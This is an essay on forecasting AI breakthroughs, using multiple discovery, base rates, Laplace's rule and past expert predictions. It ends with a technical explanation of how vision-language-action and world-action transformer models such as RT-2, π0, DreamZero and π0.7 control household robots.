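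Robert Merton, another sociologist, found 261 cases of multiple discovery in 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily, and remarked that scholars had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon itself since the early nineteenth century. The historian John Hedley Brooke reports Merton's view that multiple discoveries are the rule. Merton thought that when a discovery has only one discoverer, other people would usually have made it if the first had not announced it.

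A list of coincidences cannot show how common they are, so Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that also count discoveries made only once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. From this, Clancy estimates that the risk of being beaten is about 2.5 percent over a whole project. In one structural biology study, separate teams had independently worked on 2.9 percent of the proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of American patents.

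Promising ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that ideas whose importance is visible beforehand probably have several potential discoverers, while those whose importance emerges only later may have very few. The transformer partly fits both descriptions. Many teams wanted a faster translation system, so another team would probably have built something like it, but few people were looking for a general-purpose language model.

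How much would this help someone who wants a date? If an idea has the same chance p of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 to 3 percent, the chance that nobody finds the idea in twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. For an important idea, Clancy considers a p of 10 percent, which lowers that chance to 12 percent. At that rate, the discovery has about an even chance of coming within seven years, but a one in twenty chance of taking more than 28. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure for the next AI method could be much higher or lower.

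Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out everything that nobody found. Ten teams may all look in the wrong place for a better way to train robots. The number of researchers working on a problem shows that it is important and raises the chance of a solution, but does not show that a solution is near. Ogburn and Thomas themselves concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, but still cannot be known in advance.

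### Programmes that met their dates

In 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would go to the Moon before the end of the decade, and in July 1969 two astronauts landed there. When he gave that date, the project depended on inventions nobody had made yet, including some of the new alloys he said the rocket would need.

Deutsch uses this case to defend his position in *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*. Kennedy's engineers faced known problems, such as heat and stress, and others that nobody could list because nobody had been to the Moon. Deutsch says that rational people could expect the mission to succeed, but that nobody could give a probability of success until the project was far advanced. He concedes more than he intends, because the people who spent enormous sums on a plan with a deadline must have thought success likely enough to justify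 the cost, whether or not they put a number on it.

A better explanation of the programme's success is that its engineers already knew the relevant physics. For a rocket,

m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/u)

where m₀ is its mass at launch, m₁ is its mass when the fuel has run out, Δv is the change in speed it needs and u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit around the Earth takes a Δv of roughly 9 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With exhaust at 4 kilometres per second, the ratio is e^2.25, or about 9.5. A rocket must therefore weigh about 9.5 tonnes at launch for each tonne, including the empty rocket, that reaches orbit. That is difficult but possible, and an engineer can work it out before building anything.

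Brooks's analogy is about people who could not do this calculation. He compares deep learning to the aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Better aeroplanes will change the world, he says, but they will never reach the Moon. That takes rockets, and AI researchers have not invented their rocket and do not know how strong the gravity is. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have shown whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough to reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the pull of the Earth.

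Chemical rockets could easily have been unable to reach orbit. For planets of the same density, both surface gravity and the speed needed for orbit grow in proportion to the diameter. On a planet twice as wide as the Earth, the required speed would rise from 9 kilometres per second to about 18, and the mass ratio from 9.5 to 90. On a planet four times as wide, the mass ratio would be about 8,000. Brooks thinks chemical rockets would probably fail on the first planet and might never be enough on the second. Whether a project is routine or hopeless can therefore depend on a single number that nobody has measured.

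The analogy explains Brooks's view better than it supports it. He admits that he held the view before he found the analogy. An aeroplane cannot fly to the Moon because there is no air on the way, but he does not identify an equivalent reason why deep learning must fall short of human-level intelligence. He also wrote around 2020, before the language models that most surprised people, and about human-level intelligence rather than robots. One reader commented that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there are many useful machines between today's AI and a human-level one. If so, researchers may learn what is missing as they build these machines.

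### Ideas that are already in print

Popper assumes that the knowledge does not exist yet, but sometimes it does and hardly anyone has noticed. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes the laws of heredity, which Gregor Mendel worked out in 1865 and three other scientists rediscovered in 1900. Clancy cites the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might be able to help. Soviet mathematicians had already done extensive work on such problems.

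An observer could in principle find a neglected idea by reading, but not one that doesn't exist yet. Popper's defenders can fairly reply that knowing a paper exists is different from knowing what its method can do, and that knowledge of what the method can do may be as new as any invention, as it was with the transformer.

Hindsight makes breakthroughs look easier to foresee than they were. MacIntyre mentions a board game about the battle of Gettysburg in which a moderately good player can win for the Confederates, although General Lee lost. The player knows where the battle will happen, how long it will last and which units will arrive, whereas Lee did not know there would be a battle at Gettysburg. Anyone who now picks out the transformer paper from the thousands published around 2017 has the same advantage over the people who read it that summer.

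### Which kind of problem a general-purpose robot is

The Moon landing met its date because its engineers had a route, meaning a set of steps that known principles said would work if people did each one well enough. The same goal had no known route in 1820. Other problems have not even occurred to anyone, and what a forecaster can say is different in each case:

| Kind of problem | Example | What a forecast can offer |
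|---|---|---|
| Known problem, known route | Landing on the Moon, seen from 1962 | A date, based on the remaining work and the money available |
| Known problem, no known route | Landing on the Moon, seen from 1820 | What success would look like, and perhaps a rough chance per year |
| Problem nobody has stated | Storing nuclear waste, seen from 1890 | Nothing specific |

People who think the route to general-purpose robots is known can point out that the main parts already work separately. Robots learn narrow tasks from demonstrations and walk with learned controllers, and robot vacuum cleaners navigate unfamiliar floors. On this view, the remaining work is to collect more data, make better hands and improve reliability, much as Kennedy's engineers had to make better alloys. However, those engineers could calculate how much thrust they needed. A robot maker with a known route should likewise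 be able to estimate how much data will reduce broken plates to a number a family would accept.

The opposing argument is that partial success does not show that a method can reach the final goal. Nineteenth-century engineers had gunpowder rockets but could not tell from them whether a much larger rocket could reach the Moon. Likewise, a robot that puts fruit on a plate may depend on a method that can never cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. People who take this view can also point out that no robot can cope with most homes. This is weak evidence that a principle is missing, because even a known method produces failures until someone has done enough work on it.

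People have long wanted mechanical servants, so the goal is clear, but there may also be problems in reaching it that nobody has identified. The engineers who built a self-driving car in the 1980s probably did not plan for taxi passengers who leave the door open. Household robots will surely meet similar surprises, some easy to fix and others not. Nobody can give a current example, because any problem that someone can describe has already been identified.

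The most plausible answer is that moving around and doing narrow tasks seem to be engineering problems with a known route to a solution, while reliable handling of unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places may or may not have one. A general-purpose robot needs all of these abilities, so its arrival date depends on whichever takes longest to develop. Even an excellent forecast for walking is of little use in predicting that date if nobody knows how to make the hands reliable.

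A forecaster can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose she gives a 60 percent chance that the route is known, an 80 percent chance of general-purpose robots by 2045 if it is, and a 25 percent chance if it is not. These figures are invented for the example. Her overall estimate is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58

or 58 percent. If she lowers the first figure from 60 to 30 percent, the result falls to about 42 percent. Deutsch would reject the whole exercise, because he thinks that nobody can attach a probability to a discovery. Yet someone who is deciding whether to build a robot factory or train as a cleaner has to act on some estimate, and it helps to see that much of the disagreement comes from the first number. Evidence about how robots fail, and whether more training fixes those failures, could change it.

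## What past forecasts and base rates say about the next breakthrough

Anyone who needs a numerical estimate for an unknown discovery can check how accurate similar forecasts have been, or count how often similar discoveries have occurred. Popper's argument doesn't rule out either method, because neither requires knowing what the discovery will be. Brooks's forecast of a "next big thing" in AI is a useful first case because he published it with dates and has reviewed it every January since.

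### Brooks's forecast of the next big thing

In January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next breakthrough would come between 2023 and 2027 and that earlier claims to have found it would come to nothing. He did not say how anyone would recognize the real one. One commenter objected that deep learning would not go away, just as the heat engine outlived the steam engine. Brooks replied that he was predicting a new focus of hype, which applicants to the top graduate schools would mention more often than "deep learning", their favourite phrase at the time.

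Four years later, Brooks (2022) was stricter, writing in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if only derivatives of deep learning arrived. He named transformers as one of the things exciting people, but thought large language models were less important than people imagined. A month after the release of ChatGPT, Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, pointed instead to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, though he doubted that it would last. In January 2024, he counted language models as fulfilling his prediction.

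He was probably right by the 2018 standard, though he has published no count of graduate applications, but he earned the bad grade by the 2022 standard. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) also treats language models as the predicted event. However, nobody agreed beforehand on a rule for judging the forecast, and he graded it himself.

How hard was the date to get right? Brooks says he succeeded because "next big things" in AI have a common pattern and take similar lengths of time. His own list allows a rough check. In 2022 he counted neural networks three times and named seven other holders of the title, among them heuristic search, reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference. That makes ten in the 62 years between 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and 2018. If events arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, the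 chance that none arrives in t years is

e^(−rt)

With r at 10/62, the chance of five years without an event is 45 percent, and the chance of at least one event in the next five is 55 percent. The chance of both is the product, 25 percent, so someone who chose Brooks's window with no insight would have been right about one time in four. Brooks's success is therefore only weak evidence that he had insight.

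Brooks's forecast did not help identify what the breakthrough would be. Even in January 2022, a year before his forecast window opened, he had transformers on his list but did not single them out. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he was predicting the speed of research, hype and deployment and was not claiming to be clairvoyant.

His overall record also deserves less weight because many of his forecasts are only that something will not happen before a certain year, and these come true if nothing happens. In 2022 he asked himself whether he deserved credit for doubting that motorways would soon have lanes for driverless cars, when nobody was trying to build them. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, marks several such forecasts correct before their dates have arrived. He may well be right about them, but even many successes of this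 kind are little evidence that he can predict a discovery.

### Forecasts that were too early and too late

People with products to sell have often been much too optimistic. Brooks collected 23 forecasts by industry leaders about when driverless cars would arrive. Seventeen predicted they would arrive by 2021, and Brooks judged that none of those had come true or was close to doing so. General Motors had promised driverless cars for 1960 at the 1939 World's Fair, and promised them again in 1964.

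*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs.

A forecast that keeps moving to a later date can be reasonable. If a discovery had a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the expected wait would be twenty years in 1960 and, if it hadn't arrived by then, still twenty years in 2000. But keeping the estimate at 5 percent is a mistake, because decades without success are evidence that the true chance is lower.

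Experts have been just as wrong in the other direction. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said in a speech that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, read a newspaper report of it and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street soon afterwards. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, each could strike another atom. Szilard did not know which element would behave this way. Other scientists discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942. Rutherford was reasoning soundly about the methods he knew, and even Szilard, who had worked out most of the idea, could not have given a reliable date.

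In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI systems' scores on several tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), they expected 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, and just over 50 percent by 2025. He thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high, but Google published a result of 50.3 percent on June 30, 2022.

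The forecasters missed a jump of more than 40 points, but the size and direction of their error depended on timing. Had Google waited a day, the record would still have been about 7 percent, and their forecast of 12.7 percent would have been a little optimistic.

Steinhardt considered whether he had hired the wrong forecasters. But a second group, Samotsvety, which he chose for its good record, had given about a 75 percent chance that the score in 2026 would be below 50.3 percent. One commenter suggested, more plausibly, that hardly anyone had tried to do well on the test, so a low score was weak evidence of what existing methods could achieve. On an older language test, LAMBADA, the best result had similarly risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

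Forecasts improved after that shock. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH result of 69.6 percent for June 2023, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had published a year before. He had also identified most of the sources of the gain, though he forgot that larger models would be trained on more data. The earlier forecasts had been far too low, but the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, now guessed slightly too high. The median forecast in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3 percent, and the result fell just below the range the crowd had thought most likely.

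A larger study found that the underestimates were common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the answers that 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records), gave to 38 questions in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. According to Steinhardt, early in the tournament the superforecasters were 95 percent sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55 percent, when Google's model had already reached 50.3 percent or was about to.

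In 2026 the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author predicted in mid-January how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year, and by early March thought the forecast clearly too cautious.

Yet some forecast dates for broad milestones have moved later. In the spring of 2023, the Metaculus crowd expected "weakly general AI" around 2026. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028, according to the site's list of questions on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Part of the delay may come from the question itself, which requires one system to pass an odd set of tests, including a hard video game from the 1980s. A company with a very capable model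 might have no reason to put it through those tests.

Forecasters tended to be too cautious about scores on tests that a computer can take, and too optimistic about machines that must work reliably in public. Steinhardt's contest showed a similar contrast on a smaller scale, as image recognition that could withstand deliberate tampering improved more slowly than forecasters expected. It would be a mistake to move every AI forecast to an earlier date, because a household robot is more like a driverless car than a maths test.

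Predicting when something will happen is also a separate skill from predicting the direction of events. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page, where the annual industry review grades its own one-year forecasts, attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend over a billion dollars training a single model within a year, which didn't happen until later. Counting late predictions as correct is generous, however, since almost any prediction of growth will come true given enough time.

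### Whether there would be a warning

Rutherford's mistake suggests that a breakthrough may look distant until it is very close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that this is normal even for the people doing the work, which leaves outsiders little hope of predicting a breakthrough. He points out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi put the odds against a chain reaction in uranium at nine to one, three years before he led the team that built the Chicago reactor.

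The title refers to an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10 percent of the students reported it. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that people look to others before they react, and that a fire alarm works largely by making it acceptable to leave. He expects no event to do the same for AGI, because experts will always be able to say that the latest advance isn't AGI.

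He also describes a conference panel on which several eminent researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, their answers included a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Models reached about 90 percent in 2019, so the Winograd forecast seems to have held for two years, but only narrowly.

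Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often act on a danger without any single alarm, as evidence builds up and more of them begin to take it seriously. Her reply is about how people respond to AGI and doesn't address whether they could predict when it will arrive. Another objection is that Yudkowsky chose which cases to cite. The driverless car companies also worked directly on their technology, and they thought success was near when it was not. A fair test would have to count every time insiders gave a date, including the many that nobody remembers.

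Still, he is right that an absence of signs is weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough within two years. She expects clear signs in 30 percent of the cases where one is coming, and false signs in 10 percent of the cases where none is. If she sees no signs, she multiplies her odds of 1 to 4 by 0.7/0.9, which lowers the probability from 20 to about 16 percent. These figures are invented, but an absence of signs would lower her estimate substantially only if she believed that clear signs precede nearly all breakthroughs.

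### Counting past breakthroughs

If signs are unreliable and experts err in both directions, a forecaster can fall back on a base rate. The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has happened in s out of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt at AGI, and all 70 attempts failed, the chance of success is 1/72, or 1.4 percent, in the next year and 10/81, or 12 percent, over the next ten years.

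The rule has an awkward consequence. Before the first trial it gives a chance of 1/2, so it implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of building AGI within a year. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, replaced this assumption in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He chose a first-year chance p by looking at how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded. After n failures, the chance for the next year becomes

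1/(1/p + n)

Laplace's rule sets p to 1/2, which, after 70 failures, gives a 12 percent chance over the next ten years. Davidson preferred a p of about 1/300, which lowers the chance to roughly 2.6 percent.

Davidson counted trials by the number of researchers and the amount of computation as well as by calendar year, because a year in which ten thousand people work on a problem offers more chances of success than a year in which fifty do. The number of researchers and the amount of computation had both grown quickly, which raised his estimate. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. The method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do at the time, so it is only a starting point for a forecast.

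Step changes, unlike AGI, have happened before, so a constant-rate formula is more convenient. The chance of at least one event in t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

Three step changes occurred in the 14 years to 2026: deep learning's success in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. At that rate, the chance of another within five years is about 66 percent. Someone else might count only new ways of building or training a neural network: the perceptron of the 1950s, the popularization of backpropagation (the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change) in 1986, then deep learning and the transformer. That makes four in 70 years, which puts the five-year chance at about 25 percent.

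Brooks's forecasts show how much the estimated probability of a breakthrough depends on which event is counted. His ten "next big things" imply a 55 percent chance of another within any five years. He also predicts that by 2036 researchers will have several candidates, but no clear winner, to replace the simple artificial neuron, which dates from about 1960 and is still used in today's networks. He reasons that the high cost of training creates a huge incentive to look for something better, but that getting from the laboratory to large-scale use takes longer than people assume. Nobody has replaced that neuron in some 65 years. A rate of zero would imply that it can never be replaced, so Laplace's rule is more sensible here. It gives a 7 percent chance of replacement within five years and 13 percent within ten.

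| What is counted | Events | Years | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, transformer, reasoning models | 3 | 14 | 66% |
| Brooks's "next big things" before 2018 | 10 | 62 | 55% |
| Perceptron, backpropagation, deep learning, transformer | 4 | 70 | 25% |
| Replacement of the basic artificial neuron | 0 | 65 | 7% (Laplace's rule) |

These answers concern different events, so they do not contradict one another. The highest figure is the least trustworthy. Its count starts in 2012, the year of a famous success, which guarantees at least one event. Leaving out that success but keeping all 14 years lowers the chance to 51 percent. Three events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Rates reasonably compatible with three events in 14 years give a five-year chance of about 20 to 96 percent.

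Most breakthroughs in AI may do little for robots. If one in three solved a problem that holds robots back, the effective rate would be a third of r, and the 66 percent probability would drop to 30 percent. One in three is a guess, since nobody knows the true fraction, but any fraction below one lowers the probability. People who quote a rate for AI in general tend to leave out this adjustment.

### When AI does part of the research

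All these rates come from a period when people did the research. If AI systems double the pace of discovery, the 66 percent becomes 88 percent and the 25 percent becomes 44 percent. Whether that is happening can partly be measured, and the companies that build the systems have published some figures.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher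 a few days, though people still set the priorities.

The companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. There is less independent evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported in September that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

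Even accurate shares of the work would not translate directly into speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, says that if a fraction f of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/k)

If the 26 percent of research that Claude leads took no time at all, which is a generous assumption, research as a whole would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. That would raise the 66 percent to 76 percent and the 25 percent to 32 percent. The calculation assumes that the share of work equals the share of time, which may be wrong, and it ignores projects that become worthwhile only because AI reduces the work they require. Still, automating a large share of the work can produce only modest gains as long as people must do the rest.

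Software development seems to have such a bottleneck. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

Past rates of discovery also depended on growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's Law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research behaves similarly, some of AI's help will go to maintaining the old rate. Davidson's method of counting researchers would need the same correction, because a million copies of a model that try similar ideas make fewer than a million independent attempts.

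The newest models are close to the line Epoch AI's index has followed since 2024, so the overall trend has not sped up during 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is decent evidence against a large acceleration so far. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because Claude's reported share was below 1 percent as recently as February and the design of the models released this autumn comes mostly from earlier work. A new method's benefits can also take years to appear in such a trend, as the transformer's did.

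A cautious forecaster might therefore raise the old rates by perhaps a third and review them in a year. She should raise them less for discoveries that depend on experiments with robots. An AI system can write the control program in minutes, but if the experiment is to load a dishwasher a thousand times, someone still has to wait for the robot to do it and clean up when it breaks something.

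## How a transformer controls a robot

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot at a kitchen counter, "Put the cup in the sink." That command doesn't include the numbers the robot's motors need, such as the angle each joint should reach within the next fiftieth of a second.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, produces those numbers from camera images and words. Developers start with a transformer already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. An image encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector of the same length as the word vectors. Attention can then link the word "cup" to the patches that show a cup.

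### Movements as text

Google's first system of this kind, RT-1, had only 35 million parameters. According to *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), it turned the last 15 camera images and the instruction into 81 tokens, which a transformer used to produce the next movement. A convolutional network, an older design that slides small filters across a picture, processed the images.

For its successor, *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained existing vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters to write movements as if they were text. Each command consists of eight whole numbers. The first indicates whether the task is finished, the next three how far to move the robot's hand along each axis, the next three how far to turn it, and the last how far to open the gripper. To get whole numbers, the researchers divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins.

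If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in one command, each bin covers 20/256 centimetres, or about 0.8 millimetres. No movement falls in bin 128, 2 centimetres forward in bin 153 and 2 centimetres down in bin 102. To reach towards the cup with an open gripper, the model might therefore write "0 153 128 102 128 128 128 255". (These ranges are invented. The paper's own sample command has only seven numbers, so one seems to be missing.)

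Training works as it does for a language model. The input is a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to put a cup in the sink, and the model learns to predict the string of numbers from a demonstration. One of the original models already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In another, the researchers reassigned the 256 rarest tokens to represent the numbers. When the robot runs, a filter blocks all tokens that aren't valid movements, so the model can't answer in words.

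Brohan and his co-authors found that mixing web images and text into the robot training produced policies that generalized better than training on robot data alone. RT-2 could apply a familiar movement to an object it had seen only in the web data, but its physical skills were limited to those in the robot data.

The method is slow because the network has to run again for every token. The largest RT-2 model ran on a cluster of chips in the cloud and issued one to three commands a second, and a version with 5 billion parameters issued about five. Five commands of eight tokens each come to 40 tokens a second, while a robot with two arms can need 700 numbers a second. Researchers later narrowed the gap with FAST. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that FAST compresses a sequence of movements into fewer tokens.

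### Blocks of continuous movement

The robotics company Physical Intelligence took a different approach to the problem of speed. Its model π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) combines a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with a network of 300 million, called the action expert, that produces movements. The vision-language model processes images and words, and the action expert processes joint positions and movements. Both are parts of one transformer and exchange information only through attention.

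The action expert outputs a block of 50 commands at once, as continuous numbers instead of bins. The size of a block is

joints × commands per second × seconds

A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per command, one for each joint and gripper. At 50 commands a second, a one-second block contains 14 × 50 = 700 numbers.

The simplest way to train such a network is to minimize the squared difference between its output and the demonstrated movement, but this can fail when demonstrators do the same task differently. Suppose the tap is in the way, and half of the demonstrators carried the cup 3 centimetres to its left and half 3 centimetres to its right. The output with the smallest squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs into the tap.

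Flow matching avoids this by training the network to turn random noise into one of the demonstrated movements. For each training example, a program takes a demonstrated block A, draws a block of random numbers ε of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two blocks:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives this mixture, along with τ and the observation o (the images, the instruction and the joint positions). It outputs a velocity v, the direction and rate at which the mixture should change to become the demonstration. Training minimizes the average of

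‖v(A^τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their own rule for generating movements works only with A − ε. That rule starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and adds the velocity in small steps of size δ:

A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δv

With δ at 0.1, the noise becomes a movement in ten steps.

The example of the tap shows why the result isn't an average. Movements to the right are positive, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that halfway through, at τ = 0.5, the sideways movement is 1. If the demonstration went right (+3), the noise must have been −1, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. If it went left (−3), the noise must have been 5, which almost never happens. The network therefore learns to treat a value of 1 at this stage as a movement to the right, with a velocity of 3 − (−1) = 4. Half the time remains, so the value ends at 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is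 past the tap. If the value had been −1 at the halfway point, it would have ended at −3.

*ACG* (2025) describes this ability to represent varied human demonstrations as a strength of both flow matching and diffusion, a closely related method that also turns noise into data. Flow matching is a method for training a network and generating outputs from it, so a developer could use it with a transformer or another design.

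### How a slow model keeps up with a fast robot

On a consumer graphics card, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a block of actions. Encoding three camera images takes 14 milliseconds, processing the observation takes 32, and the ten flow-matching steps take 27. These steps are fast because the images and words don't change between them, so the program can store their keys and values and rerun only the small network.

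A robot that moves 50 times a second needs a command every 20 milliseconds. π0 would be almost four times too slow if it produced one command per run, but each run produces 50. The robot executes 25 of them, which takes half a second, and then switches to a new set, so the model has to run only twice a second.

This makes the robot slower to react. If someone nudges the cup just after the cameras take their pictures, the robot may execute 25 more commands before the model receives new pictures, and the model then needs 73 milliseconds to process them. For up to 0.57 seconds, the hand keeps moving toward the cup's old position. A cup sliding at 20 centimetres a second would move more than 11 centimetres in that time.

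Shorter blocks would make the robot react faster. With five commands per block, the longest delay would fall to about 0.17 seconds, though the model would have to run ten times a second. But the robot could also change course with each new block, and if it chose the left of the tap and then the right, it might move back and forth in front of it. Black and his co-authors also tried averaging the overlapping blocks from successive runs, and the robot did worse. They don't say why, but averaging a path to the left with a path to the right would bring back the collision with the tap.

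Newer systems compute the next block while the robot executes the current one. If a run takes 127 milliseconds, the robot executes six or seven old commands in the meantime, and the new block must continue smoothly from them. Physical Intelligence simulates delays of up to 12 commands during training so that the network learns to complete a movement that has already begun. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* proposes starting the computation from the robot's most recent movements instead of from noise. This is plausible because the next half-second of movement usually resembles the last.

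### Predicting video and movement together

A world-action model predicts what the cameras will see as well as what the robot should do. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) treats the camera prediction as the main difference from a VLA, which conventionally predicts only the movements. The best-documented example is DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that Ye, Ge and colleagues built at NVIDIA from an existing video generator and described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026).

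Some researchers argue that vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from the wrong kind of model, one trained on still images and captions. This training data has plenty about what a shoelace is but little about how one comes undone. A VLA may therefore find a shoelace it has never seen, yet fail to untie it unless its robot data included that skill. Web videos show how things move, although they don't record the forces or joint angles involved.

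The joint prediction is equivalent to two simpler ones:

P(video, movements) = P(video) × P(movements, given the video)

All three probabilities also depend on the instruction and what the robot has sensed so far. For the cup, the first factor is the probability of a short video of the gripper closing around the handle, and the second is the probability of the movements of the robot's joints that would produce that video. According to *Action Images* (2026), most earlier video-based systems worked in two stages, first predicting the video and then deriving the movements from it. DreamZero predicts both in one transformer, which starts with noisy versions of the video and movements and removes the noise from both together by flow matching.

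Ye and colleagues found that the robot's movements closely matched the video DreamZero predicted, even when the video was wrong, and that most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the video. If the video shows the gripper closing beside the handle, the robot will close its gripper there. A better video generator should therefore make a better robot, though a video can look convincing and still put the handle a centimetre out of place.

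Generating video takes a lot of computation. The first version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to produce a block of 48 commands, enough for 1.6 seconds of movement. Even if the robot had computed the next block while carrying out the current one, it would have stood still for about four seconds between blocks. The researchers cut the time to 150 milliseconds by splitting the work between two chips, reusing intermediate results, storing numbers less precisely and reducing the number of denoising steps from 16 to one. To make a single step work, they trained the model to produce finished movements from video that was still mostly noise.

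After the robot executes a block, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory. Errors in one film therefore don't carry over into the next, as they would in a long generated video.

### What π0.7 receives

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is mainly a VLA but gets help from a separate video and image model. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *π0.7*, it consists of Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that processes text and images, and an action expert with 860 million. The design resembles that of π0, and most of what is new lies in the inputs:

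| Input | Example for the cup | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Images from up to four cameras | The counter from the front, and the view from each wrist | Shows where things are now |
| Up to six past images per camera, one second apart | The cup before an arm hid it | Lets movements depend on things no longer in view |
| Joint positions, present and past | The left elbow at 40 degrees | Gives the position of the arms |
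| Task and subtask | "Put the cup in the sink", "pick up the cup" | Identifies the overall goal and the next step |
| Up to three subgoal images | The gripper around the handle | Supplies details that the words leave out |
| Speed, quality and mistake labels | Quality 5, no mistake | Separates good recordings from bad ones |
| Control mode | "Joint" | Sets whether the output is joint positions or hand positions |

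The labels allow Physical Intelligence to train on recordings it would otherwise have to discard. Staff score the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and mark the parts where the robot made a mistake, and the length of the recording gives the speed. A network trained on a mix of careful and clumsy unlabelled demonstrations tends towards a mixture of the two, but labels allow it to learn from the clumsy ones and still produce careful work on request. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15 percent of the recordings for that task reached.

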